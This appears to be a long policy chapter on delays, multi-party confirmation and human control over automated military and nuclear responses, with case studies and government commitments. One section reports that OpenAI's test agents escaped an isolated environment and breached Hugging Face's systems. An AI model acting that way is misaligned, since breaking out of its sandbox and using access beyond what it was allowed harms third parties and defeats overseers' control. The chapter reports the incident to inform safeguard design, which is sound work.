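A third way of dealing with absent leaders was Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leadership. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official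 in a protected bunker.

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system nicknamed "Dead Hand", was safer than that name suggests, because it required a nuclear detonation and a person still had to decide to launch. It may also have made waiting easier, since leaders who expected retaliation even if they died had less reason to launch on warning.

However, a communications link can fail without an attack. An accidental explosion at a Soviet base combined with a broken communications line would have met the same conditions, and the official in the bunker might have been unable to distinguish this from an attack. Leaders had to activate the system first, which limited the periods of danger. But they would most likely have done so in a crisis, when the official would also have been most ready to believe in an attack.

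Perimeter may still be active in some form. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American equivalent to deter nuclear attacks on Washington. A sturdier command network would address much of the same fear without giving software a role in transferring launch authority.

### An apparent cyberattack by a state

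Suppose monitoring software at a government ministry detects an intruder at two in the morning, and the traffic seems to come from a rival state. The software immediately saves the evidence, calls the engineer on duty and disconnects the affected part of the network. If letting a real intruder continue would do 20 times as much harm as a needless disconnection, disconnecting is the better choice under the earlier decision rule whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds about 5%.

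Retaliation requires much more than proof of an intrusion. Suppose the government is 99% sure that there is an intruder. If there is one, it is 80% sure that the rival state is responsible, and if so, 90% sure that the state's leaders intended the attack. The chance that all three are true is

0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.71, or 71%.

Nearly all the doubt is about who carried out the attack and why, which the monitoring software can't measure. Waiting does little harm, because isolation has limited the damage and the government can still retaliate next week.

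A breach in July 2026 shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack began around 11 July, and Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

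The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had been testing them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask about the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were the likely source until 20 July, after a further exchange between the companies. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

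Stopping the attack took about two days, and identifying its source took about nine. A three-day timer that started with the attack would have expired on 14 July, before anyone knew the source. A government that had blamed a rival state for such an attack and struck back that week would have punished the wrong party. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The rule for striking back should therefore require attribution as well as a minimum delay, and the end of the delay should never authorise a strike by itself.

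Asking the culprit, OpenAI, would not have helped before 20 July either, because it could have denied responsibility in good faith. A government may also not know what its own automated systems have done, so asking the suspected attacker, one of the checks described earlier, is less reliable.

The account kept changing after OpenAI came forward. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had said about third-party involvement, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI and two independent research groups published long technical reports only on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). A careful rule would therefore add a further delay after investigators first name an attacker, so that others can look for mistakes.

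Nine days in one case is not a reliable guide to the next. OpenAI investigated itself and admitted what it found, which a hostile state would probably not do, though intelligence agencies may have sources that a private company lacks. The breach also supports keeping the timer out of a model's reach, because the agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI described as highly isolated.

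### Trading halts in New York, Chicago and Shanghai

Stock and futures exchanges already impose waiting rules on trading software. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A five-second trading pause came at the turning point in the important market for the E-mini, a futures contract on an index of 500 large American companies.

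Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level. In a falling market, each of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini's price more than six points in either direction, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators. The pause gives new orders time to arrive.

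CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally 0.25 points, had widened to 6.5. The software stopped trading at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. When trading resumed five seconds later, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to arrive, since it did not stop the largest seller. Its program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Five seconds is too short for most people to do much but long enough for other trading programs to respond. Similarly, a delay after an alert is most useful if new evidence can arrive during it.

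We can't tell from one pause whether the price would have kept falling without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. The pause also covered only futures, and during the next ten minutes some trades in individual securities still went through at placeholder prices that nobody had meant to use. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks.

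Longer halts worked much worse in China. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Prices fell through both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening.

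The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell as prices approach a limit because they fear being unable to sell during the halt. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed. But the explanation is plausible, because anyone who had not sold before prices reached the 7% limit had to wait until the next trading day. A waiting rule can cause the rush it is meant to prevent if people expect to lose their chance to act once the wait begins.

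### An exchange can stop everyone

An exchange can stop all its traders at the same moment, so none of them gains on the others during the pause. A state can pause only its own response, so its opponent can keep moving forces or attacking networks while the timer runs.

The nearest market parallel is from the flash crash, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on as usual. According to the regulators' preliminary report, some people thought this sent sell orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further, while others thought it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The report left the question open, though Euromoney's *FX comment* treated the harm as obvious. A pause by only one participant therefore has much weaker support than a pause for everyone.

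Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did on 6 May for trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash. A missile strike cannot be undone, which is a reason for longer delays in war than in markets. The inability to stop an opponent is a reason for shorter delays, but it matters less once a state has protected itself, for example by disconnecting the network under attack.

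### Defences that must act in seconds

Some defences are useless if delayed. A ship's guns may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, and malicious software can spread through a network before anyone reads the alert. For these defences, the waiting rule can apply to switching on the automatic system rather than to each response. After checking for airliners and friendly aircraft, a commander would approve automatic fire in a limited area for a few hours. The system would then switch off unless the commander renewed the approval.

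Permission for automatic fire should cover only the incoming weapon. Firing at the ship or base that launched it is retaliation, and stopping a missile already in flight doesn't require retaliating within seconds. Commanders should rarely approve automatic fire near a civilian airport because of the risk to airliners such as Flight 752.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They also think well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis by processing information and sending orders faster. Both effects can occur in the same country if it automates the steps before a decision and leaves the decision to people.

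### An opponent who knows the delay

An enemy who knows how long the delay is can plan an attack that finishes sooner. Varying the delay helps a little. If an attack takes ten minutes and the delay is always 15, the attack always finishes before the response. If the delay varies at random between five and 25 minutes, the average is the same, but the defender responds in time to a quarter of such attacks. Supervisors, however, sometimes get only five minutes to catch a false alarm.

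A better approach is to make sure the response is still possible after the delay. Forces that survive the attack lose little by waiting to retaliate, so an enemy gains little from knowing when retaliation could begin. But an attack could destroy ships in port or aircraft on a runway within the ten minutes, so the rule lets commanders approve force movements sooner if an independent source confirms the threat.

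An enemy can also exploit the lack of a delay. If software isolates a network after every alert, an attacker can shut the network down by causing false alerts. Designers can limit this by allowing only a few automatic isolations a day before an engineer has to approve the next one. Automatic retaliation is more dangerous, because a third country could start a war between two rivals by attacking one and making the attack look like the other's work. Schwartz and Horowitz raise a similar concern about hackers and automated nuclear systems. The risk of such a war outweighs the advantage that a known delay gives an enemy.

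### Threats that nobody can call off

Schwartz and Horowitz mainly ask whether an automated system could help a state coerce others. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would launch regardless of that risk unless its programmers had taken it into account. Handing the launch decision to a computer might therefore make the threat more believable, and a waiting rule with a human veto would remove that advantage.

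They tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version he decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. Each person in two groups of British citizens saw one version. A group of members of parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order.

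| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed likelier if NATO defied the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Respondents were less willing to defy it | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed likelier | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

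The 2023 version stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later groups to make the test harder.

Automation made the MPs less willing to defy the threat, even though it hardly changed how likely they thought Russia was to carry it out. The average estimate was about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

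The effect on MPs was also small. Nine percentage points is about ten people out of 117, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the difference as 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove to its opponents. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automated threats could coerce somewhat better in a crisis, but weak evidence that this would be because politicians found them more believable.

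Any such advantage comes at great risk to the state that makes the threat. The imaginary Russian system would launch if its sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft, so one false alarm could start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for an adversary who might build one. A state that only wants to deter an attack on itself has much less to gain from automation, because its threat to retaliate is already easier to believe.

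### Pressure to remove the delay

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Impatience could also lead states to accept it. Most alerts are false, so staff will often wait only to find that there was no attack, and after any real attack, people will point to the time lost by waiting.

A government could protect a waiting rule by delaying any decision to weaken it. A decision to lengthen the wait could take effect at once, while a decision to shorten it would take effect only after 30 days. Officials frightened during a crisis could then lengthen the wait the same day, but they probably could not shorten it until the crisis was over. The drawback is that a wait that proved too long would also take 30 days to shorten. The government could still repeal the 30-day rule, so a technical lock that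 takes several people to open would make it stronger.

Managers should also record, for every cancelled response, whether the alert was false and when during the delay the cancellation came. A ten-minute delay may be longer than necessary if most cancellations come within the first two minutes, and is probably too short if many come in the ninth. Without this record, managers can easily see the time lost to waiting after a real attack, but not the mistakes that waiting prevented.

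## Requiring several confirmations before an automated response

A waiting rule gives people time to check an alert, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does. A multi-party rule forbids a response until a set number of separate people or systems have agreed to it. The confirmers could be sensor crews, AI models, or officials, as in the concurrence proposals. The value of the rule depends on how much their mistakes differ, since three confirmers that always make the same mistakes are no better than one.

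### What makes confirmers independent

Confirmers are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Designers can't guarantee this, but they can remove the usual reasons confirmers fail together.

Designers can give each confirmer its own data, so that one bad feed can't mislead all of them, the way one misled the four American command posts in 1979. They can also have confirmers use different methods. For example, one might compare a missile's heat with records of past launches, while another calculates whether the track fits a ballistic flight. Different people should install, maintain and run each confirmer, because one careless or bribed technician could otherwise corrupt them all. No confirmer should see another's answer before giving its own.

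Hospitals have found it hard to keep a second nurse's check of a dose independent of the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

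Requiring several confirmations takes time and staff. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where second checks were "performative at best", partly because nurses saw little point in rechecking a dose that had been right for days. A duty officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may also see little point in checking the next one.

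The three designs below meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Several AI models vote | A person approves an AI's assessment | Two people judge separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Only if each model reads a different feed | Only if the person can see reports that the AI did not use | Yes |
| Separate methods | Partly, since the models learned from similar material | Yes, if the person examines the evidence | Partly, since both had similar training |
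| Separate operators | Only if different organisations run the models | Usually | Yes |
| Answers given blind | Easy to arrange | No, if the AI's answer appears first | Possible, but people must keep to it |

### Several AI models voting

A vote among AI models is appealing because they can all answer within seconds. It relies on models from different makers making different mistakes, an assumption researchers have tested repeatedly since 2025.

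*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same maker, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed.

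Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

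independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation. The three models were worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent votes. This measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, and it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

Forecasting is closer to judging a warning, because the answer isn't yet known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models' votes are worth about 1.2 independent votes. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people's votes would be worth roughly two independent votes or more.

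Larger panels help less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. Giving more weight to the better models, or counting votes in other ways, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

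Makers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same misconceptions. A maker may also build several products from one underlying model. But buying from different makers may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different makers were about as correlated as three models from Google, though their experiment doesn't show why.

A shared sensor feed is worse, because false data in it would mislead even three perfect models. Training could also give the models a shared weakness. Nobody has recorded a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the models on simulated ones. Such models might be especially likely to misclassify a simulation as a real attack if it leaked into the live system, as one did in 1979.

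Suppose two models each wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 0.25% of false alarms. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would confirm 2.9%. The second model would then stop less than half of the first one's mistakes, instead of 95%.

Disagreement between models can still be a useful reason to call a person. In Kohli's main test, at least one model disagreed with the majority on 681 of the 1,000 items. Sending those items to a person would have flagged about 250 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. Having a person review two-thirds of all cases is practical for a few serious alerts a week, but not for thousands a day.

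Adding weaker models of a different kind also makes a panel's votes somewhat more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely available models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of a panel with only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Pairing a language model with a program that only checks whether a track obeys the laws of motion seems more promising, but none of these studies tested this.

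### A person who approves an AI's assessment

An AI and a person are probably less likely than two AIs to make the same mistake, provided the person reaches a separate judgement. Automation bias can lead the person to defer to the AI instead.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education.

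Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates from Kahn and colleagues' statistical model are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. This suggests that military training helps, although the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and had volunteered for the study.

People can also reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In their experiment, they report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct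 advice. Four of the nine versions of a trial involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy trials each should have produced about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway. In many approval systems, the AI's recommendation comes first. But people who answer first can still be swayed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether figures were enemy combatants or civilians, then reversed their judgements when an AI agent disagreed at random.

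A reputation for accuracy can persuade people by itself. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, even though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### How approval becomes routine

Some of the best figures on routine approval come from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because a plan seems more worth reading.

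Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with that check. The testers were not protecting their own code, and they might have been more careful with a system that mattered to them. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is a reason for concern about any rule that requires people to approve a long series of harmless requests.

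The study also shows how little a routine approval can add to an automated check. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. A human would still be on official record as having approved every action.

A short deadline has a similar effect even on an attentive person. Suppose a duty officer needs four minutes to call the sensor site and compare its report with the AI's assessment. With ten minutes, the officer can do this and still have time to think. With only one, the officer can only decide whether to trust the AI in general, a decision that doesn't depend on the alert. When the AI is usually right, the easiest policy is to approve everything, so an approval provides no information about the particular alert.

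Designers should therefore measure how long a proper check takes before they set the deadline. They can also hide the AI's assessment until the person has looked at the sensor reports and recorded a judgement. If there is no time for that, they should treat the system as automatic and allow it only the responses they would permit without approval.

### Two people with separate evidence

Adding a second person is not enough if both people watch the same screen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid when other information contradicted it, and to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions followed but not the number of problems missed.

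A better design gives one person the satellite data and the other the radar data. Each records an answer before learning the other's, and they report to separate commanders. This design meets more of the conditions for independence than the other two, and it is the best choice for an irreversible response.

A drawback of separate confirmations is that each person sees only part of the data and may refuse to confirm a real attack that would have been obvious from the combined data. The radar operator may also have nothing to report yet because the missiles are still below the horizon. The form should therefore offer "cannot tell yet" as well as "attack" and "no attack", so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of a false alarm. Once both answers are on record, the two people can compare their data and give a second answer, and the record should keep the original answers too.

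### AI as a check on missile warnings

AI could help either operator without replacing one. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to use it in missile warning. In 2024, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

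Past false alarms give a rough idea of where each of these would help. The entries in the table are plausible guesses, because nobody has published tests of such software on these incidents.

| Use of AI | Might have exposed | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting false tracks | The moon over Norway in 1960 | The test scenario of 1979, which imitated real missiles |
| Comparing heat with known launches | Sunlight on clouds in 1983 | The Soviet training launches of March 1980, which were real |
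| Detecting faulty equipment | The failing chip of June 1980 | The falling rocket body of October 1979, which the radar had tracked correctly |

Each method can also introduce new errors. A filter that deletes false tracks may delete a real missile without anyone noticing, so it should label doubtful tracks and leave them on the screen. A new type of missile will not match any known signature, so signature matching could miss it. Software that monitors only the sensors would have missed the failed chip in 1980 because the chip was not in a sensor.

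Agahi also cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that an AI may lack. An enemy could also exploit the software. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, can misidentify specially altered data with high confidence, and they knew of no complete solution.

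### When merging the sensors removes a check

In September 2026, the Pentagon was asking companies for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires new data to appear within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. It also requires the system to produce alerts with confidence scores, for use by human analysts or in automated processes. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to the difficulty of interpreting unclear data about fast-moving objects.

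The solicitation covers warning and tracking and does not mention launching nuclear weapons. A working system could save officers from comparing several screens by hand, leaving more time for the checks that only people can make, but it would not make the radar detect a missile any earlier.

Merging the data could remove the check that dual phenomenology provides. An officer who sees only "attack, 94% confidence" can't tell whether the satellite and the radar both reported missiles, or whether the satellite was very confident and the radar found nothing. The officer also can't use the merged score to confirm the satellite's alarm, because that alarm is already part of the score. An error in the merging software could then mislead the officer even if both sensors were right.

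A drone-detection project produced an error of this kind. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports a test on background noise in which three detectors all correctly found no drone. Each detector also gave its confidence in its answer, but the software that merged the results treated these figures as confidence that a drone was present and calculated a threat score of 0.68. The developers found and corrected the fault. Anyone looking at the three separate answers would have seen at once that the score was wrong.

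The solution is to merge the data for speed but keep the sensor reports separate for confirmation. A merged score could be enough to wake the staff or start reversible precautions. Before a strike, the rule would still require a report from each kind of sensor, sent over a line that bypasses the merging software. Direct feeds at American command posts provided this kind of separate check in June 1980.

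The Defense Innovation Unit requires the software to show its reasoning and where its data came from. That information would help an analyst who had time to read it, but it would have no effect on an automated process that acts on the score alone.

### Testing the rule before relying on it

Testing confirmers on cases with known answers is the only way to find out whether they are independent enough. The tests should run on equipment with no connection to live warning displays or weapons, because in 1979 simulated attack data appeared on live warning displays. Anthropic's study is a useful model because the testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and approving the dangerous command had no effect.

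1. Prepare a long run of routine alerts, and insert known false alarms and known attacks at unpredictable times, some of them late in the shift. The false alarms should include natural causes, a broken sensor and false data in several feeds.
2. Have each confirmer answer separately, under the deadline that would apply in practice.
3. Record wrong approvals as a share of false alarms, wrong refusals as a share of real attacks, and the time each answer took. An answer that misses the deadline counts as a refusal.
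4. Compare how often two confirmers err on the same case with how often they would if their errors were independent.
5. Repeat the test with one confirmer compromised, so that it approves everything. Then repeat it with that confirmer refusing everything.

The last step needs both versions because an intruder might want to cause a response or prevent one. Suppose each confirmer approves 5% of false alarms and refuses 5% of real attacks, and their errors are independent.

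| Rule and condition | False alarms approved | Real attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two, all working | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Both of two, one approves everything | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two, one refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Two of three, all working | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Two of three, one approves everything | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Two of three, one refuses everything | 0.3% | 9.8% |

The two-of-three rule looks better when every confirmer works properly, and it still works if one is lost. But if an intruder controls one confirmer, the rule approves nearly twice as many false alarms as a single honest confirmer would. Requiring both of two confirmers is safer for a strike, as long as the state can still retaliate after a refusal. Two of three is better for defences that have to keep working, such as isolating a network.

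Real results will be worse than the table wherever confirmers' errors are correlated, so testers should compare the rate of joint errors with each confirmer's own error rate. If a second confirmer hardly reduces wrong approvals, the designers should give it different data or a different method rather than add a third of the same kind.

To show with 95% confidence that a rule approves fewer than 1% of false alarms, testers would also need to run it on about 300 varied false alarms with no wrong approvals. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. AI models can get through that many in a day, but human crews can't, so estimates for people will remain rougher.

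Exercises can't reproduce the fear that a real warning would cause, and crews who expect a test may be more alert than usual. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones. Testers should repeat the procedure whenever a supplier updates a model, because an update could change the model's errors so that two confirmers that used to disagree start making the same mistakes.

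## What governments have agreed about AI and launch decisions

Governments' public commitments about AI and nuclear weapons are much less specific than the rules on delays and multi-party confirmation described so far. Most are one- or two-sentence promises that people will stay in control, and none is a treaty.

### From "in the loop" to "human control"

In 2021 an American commission on AI recommended restricting its use in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested that the government rule out such use. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department colleagues found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI this way. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end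 nuclear use. Britain and France adopted similar wording that year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the United States also endorsed such wording in 2024 at an international summit on military AI.

Because the wording includes "informing", it covers the steps before the order, so a person would have to take part in assessing a warning as well as in deciding how to respond.

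The US Congress has dealt mainly with the steps that follow a launch order. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The statement does not cover how to check a warning of attack.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

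Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both countries' summaries was a win, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. The sentence is also narrower than the American promise of 2022, because it covers only the decision. It would allow software to assess the warning, choose the targets and send the order, as long as a person decided to launch.

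### The vote on resolution 80/23

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

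In the preamble, the drafters expressed concern that AI could shorten "action and response windows", but they set no minimum time in the paragraphs that follow.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution quotes promises made by three of them, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained.

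More governments supported a text on military AI in general. A UN committee approved it in November by 166 votes to 5, compared with 115 to 8 for the nuclear text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to AI) and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), the US government said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government said AI "must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons. Neither the dialogue nor the channel came with any means of verification or enforcement.

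Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under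 human control.

Bessent's version is much broader than the 2024 sentence because it applies to every major military operation. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not settled which operations count as major. It is unclear whether officials also held a session of the dialogue before the November deadline.

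On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

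The natural group for a wider commitment is the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. A senior American official called talks among the five "the next logical, natural step" in February 2026, Space War reported. In September, however, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. He was still calling for a formal commitment in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The association reported on 1 November that nuclear-weapon states had consulted one another.

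| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies of 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | National policy |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | US Congress | Carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
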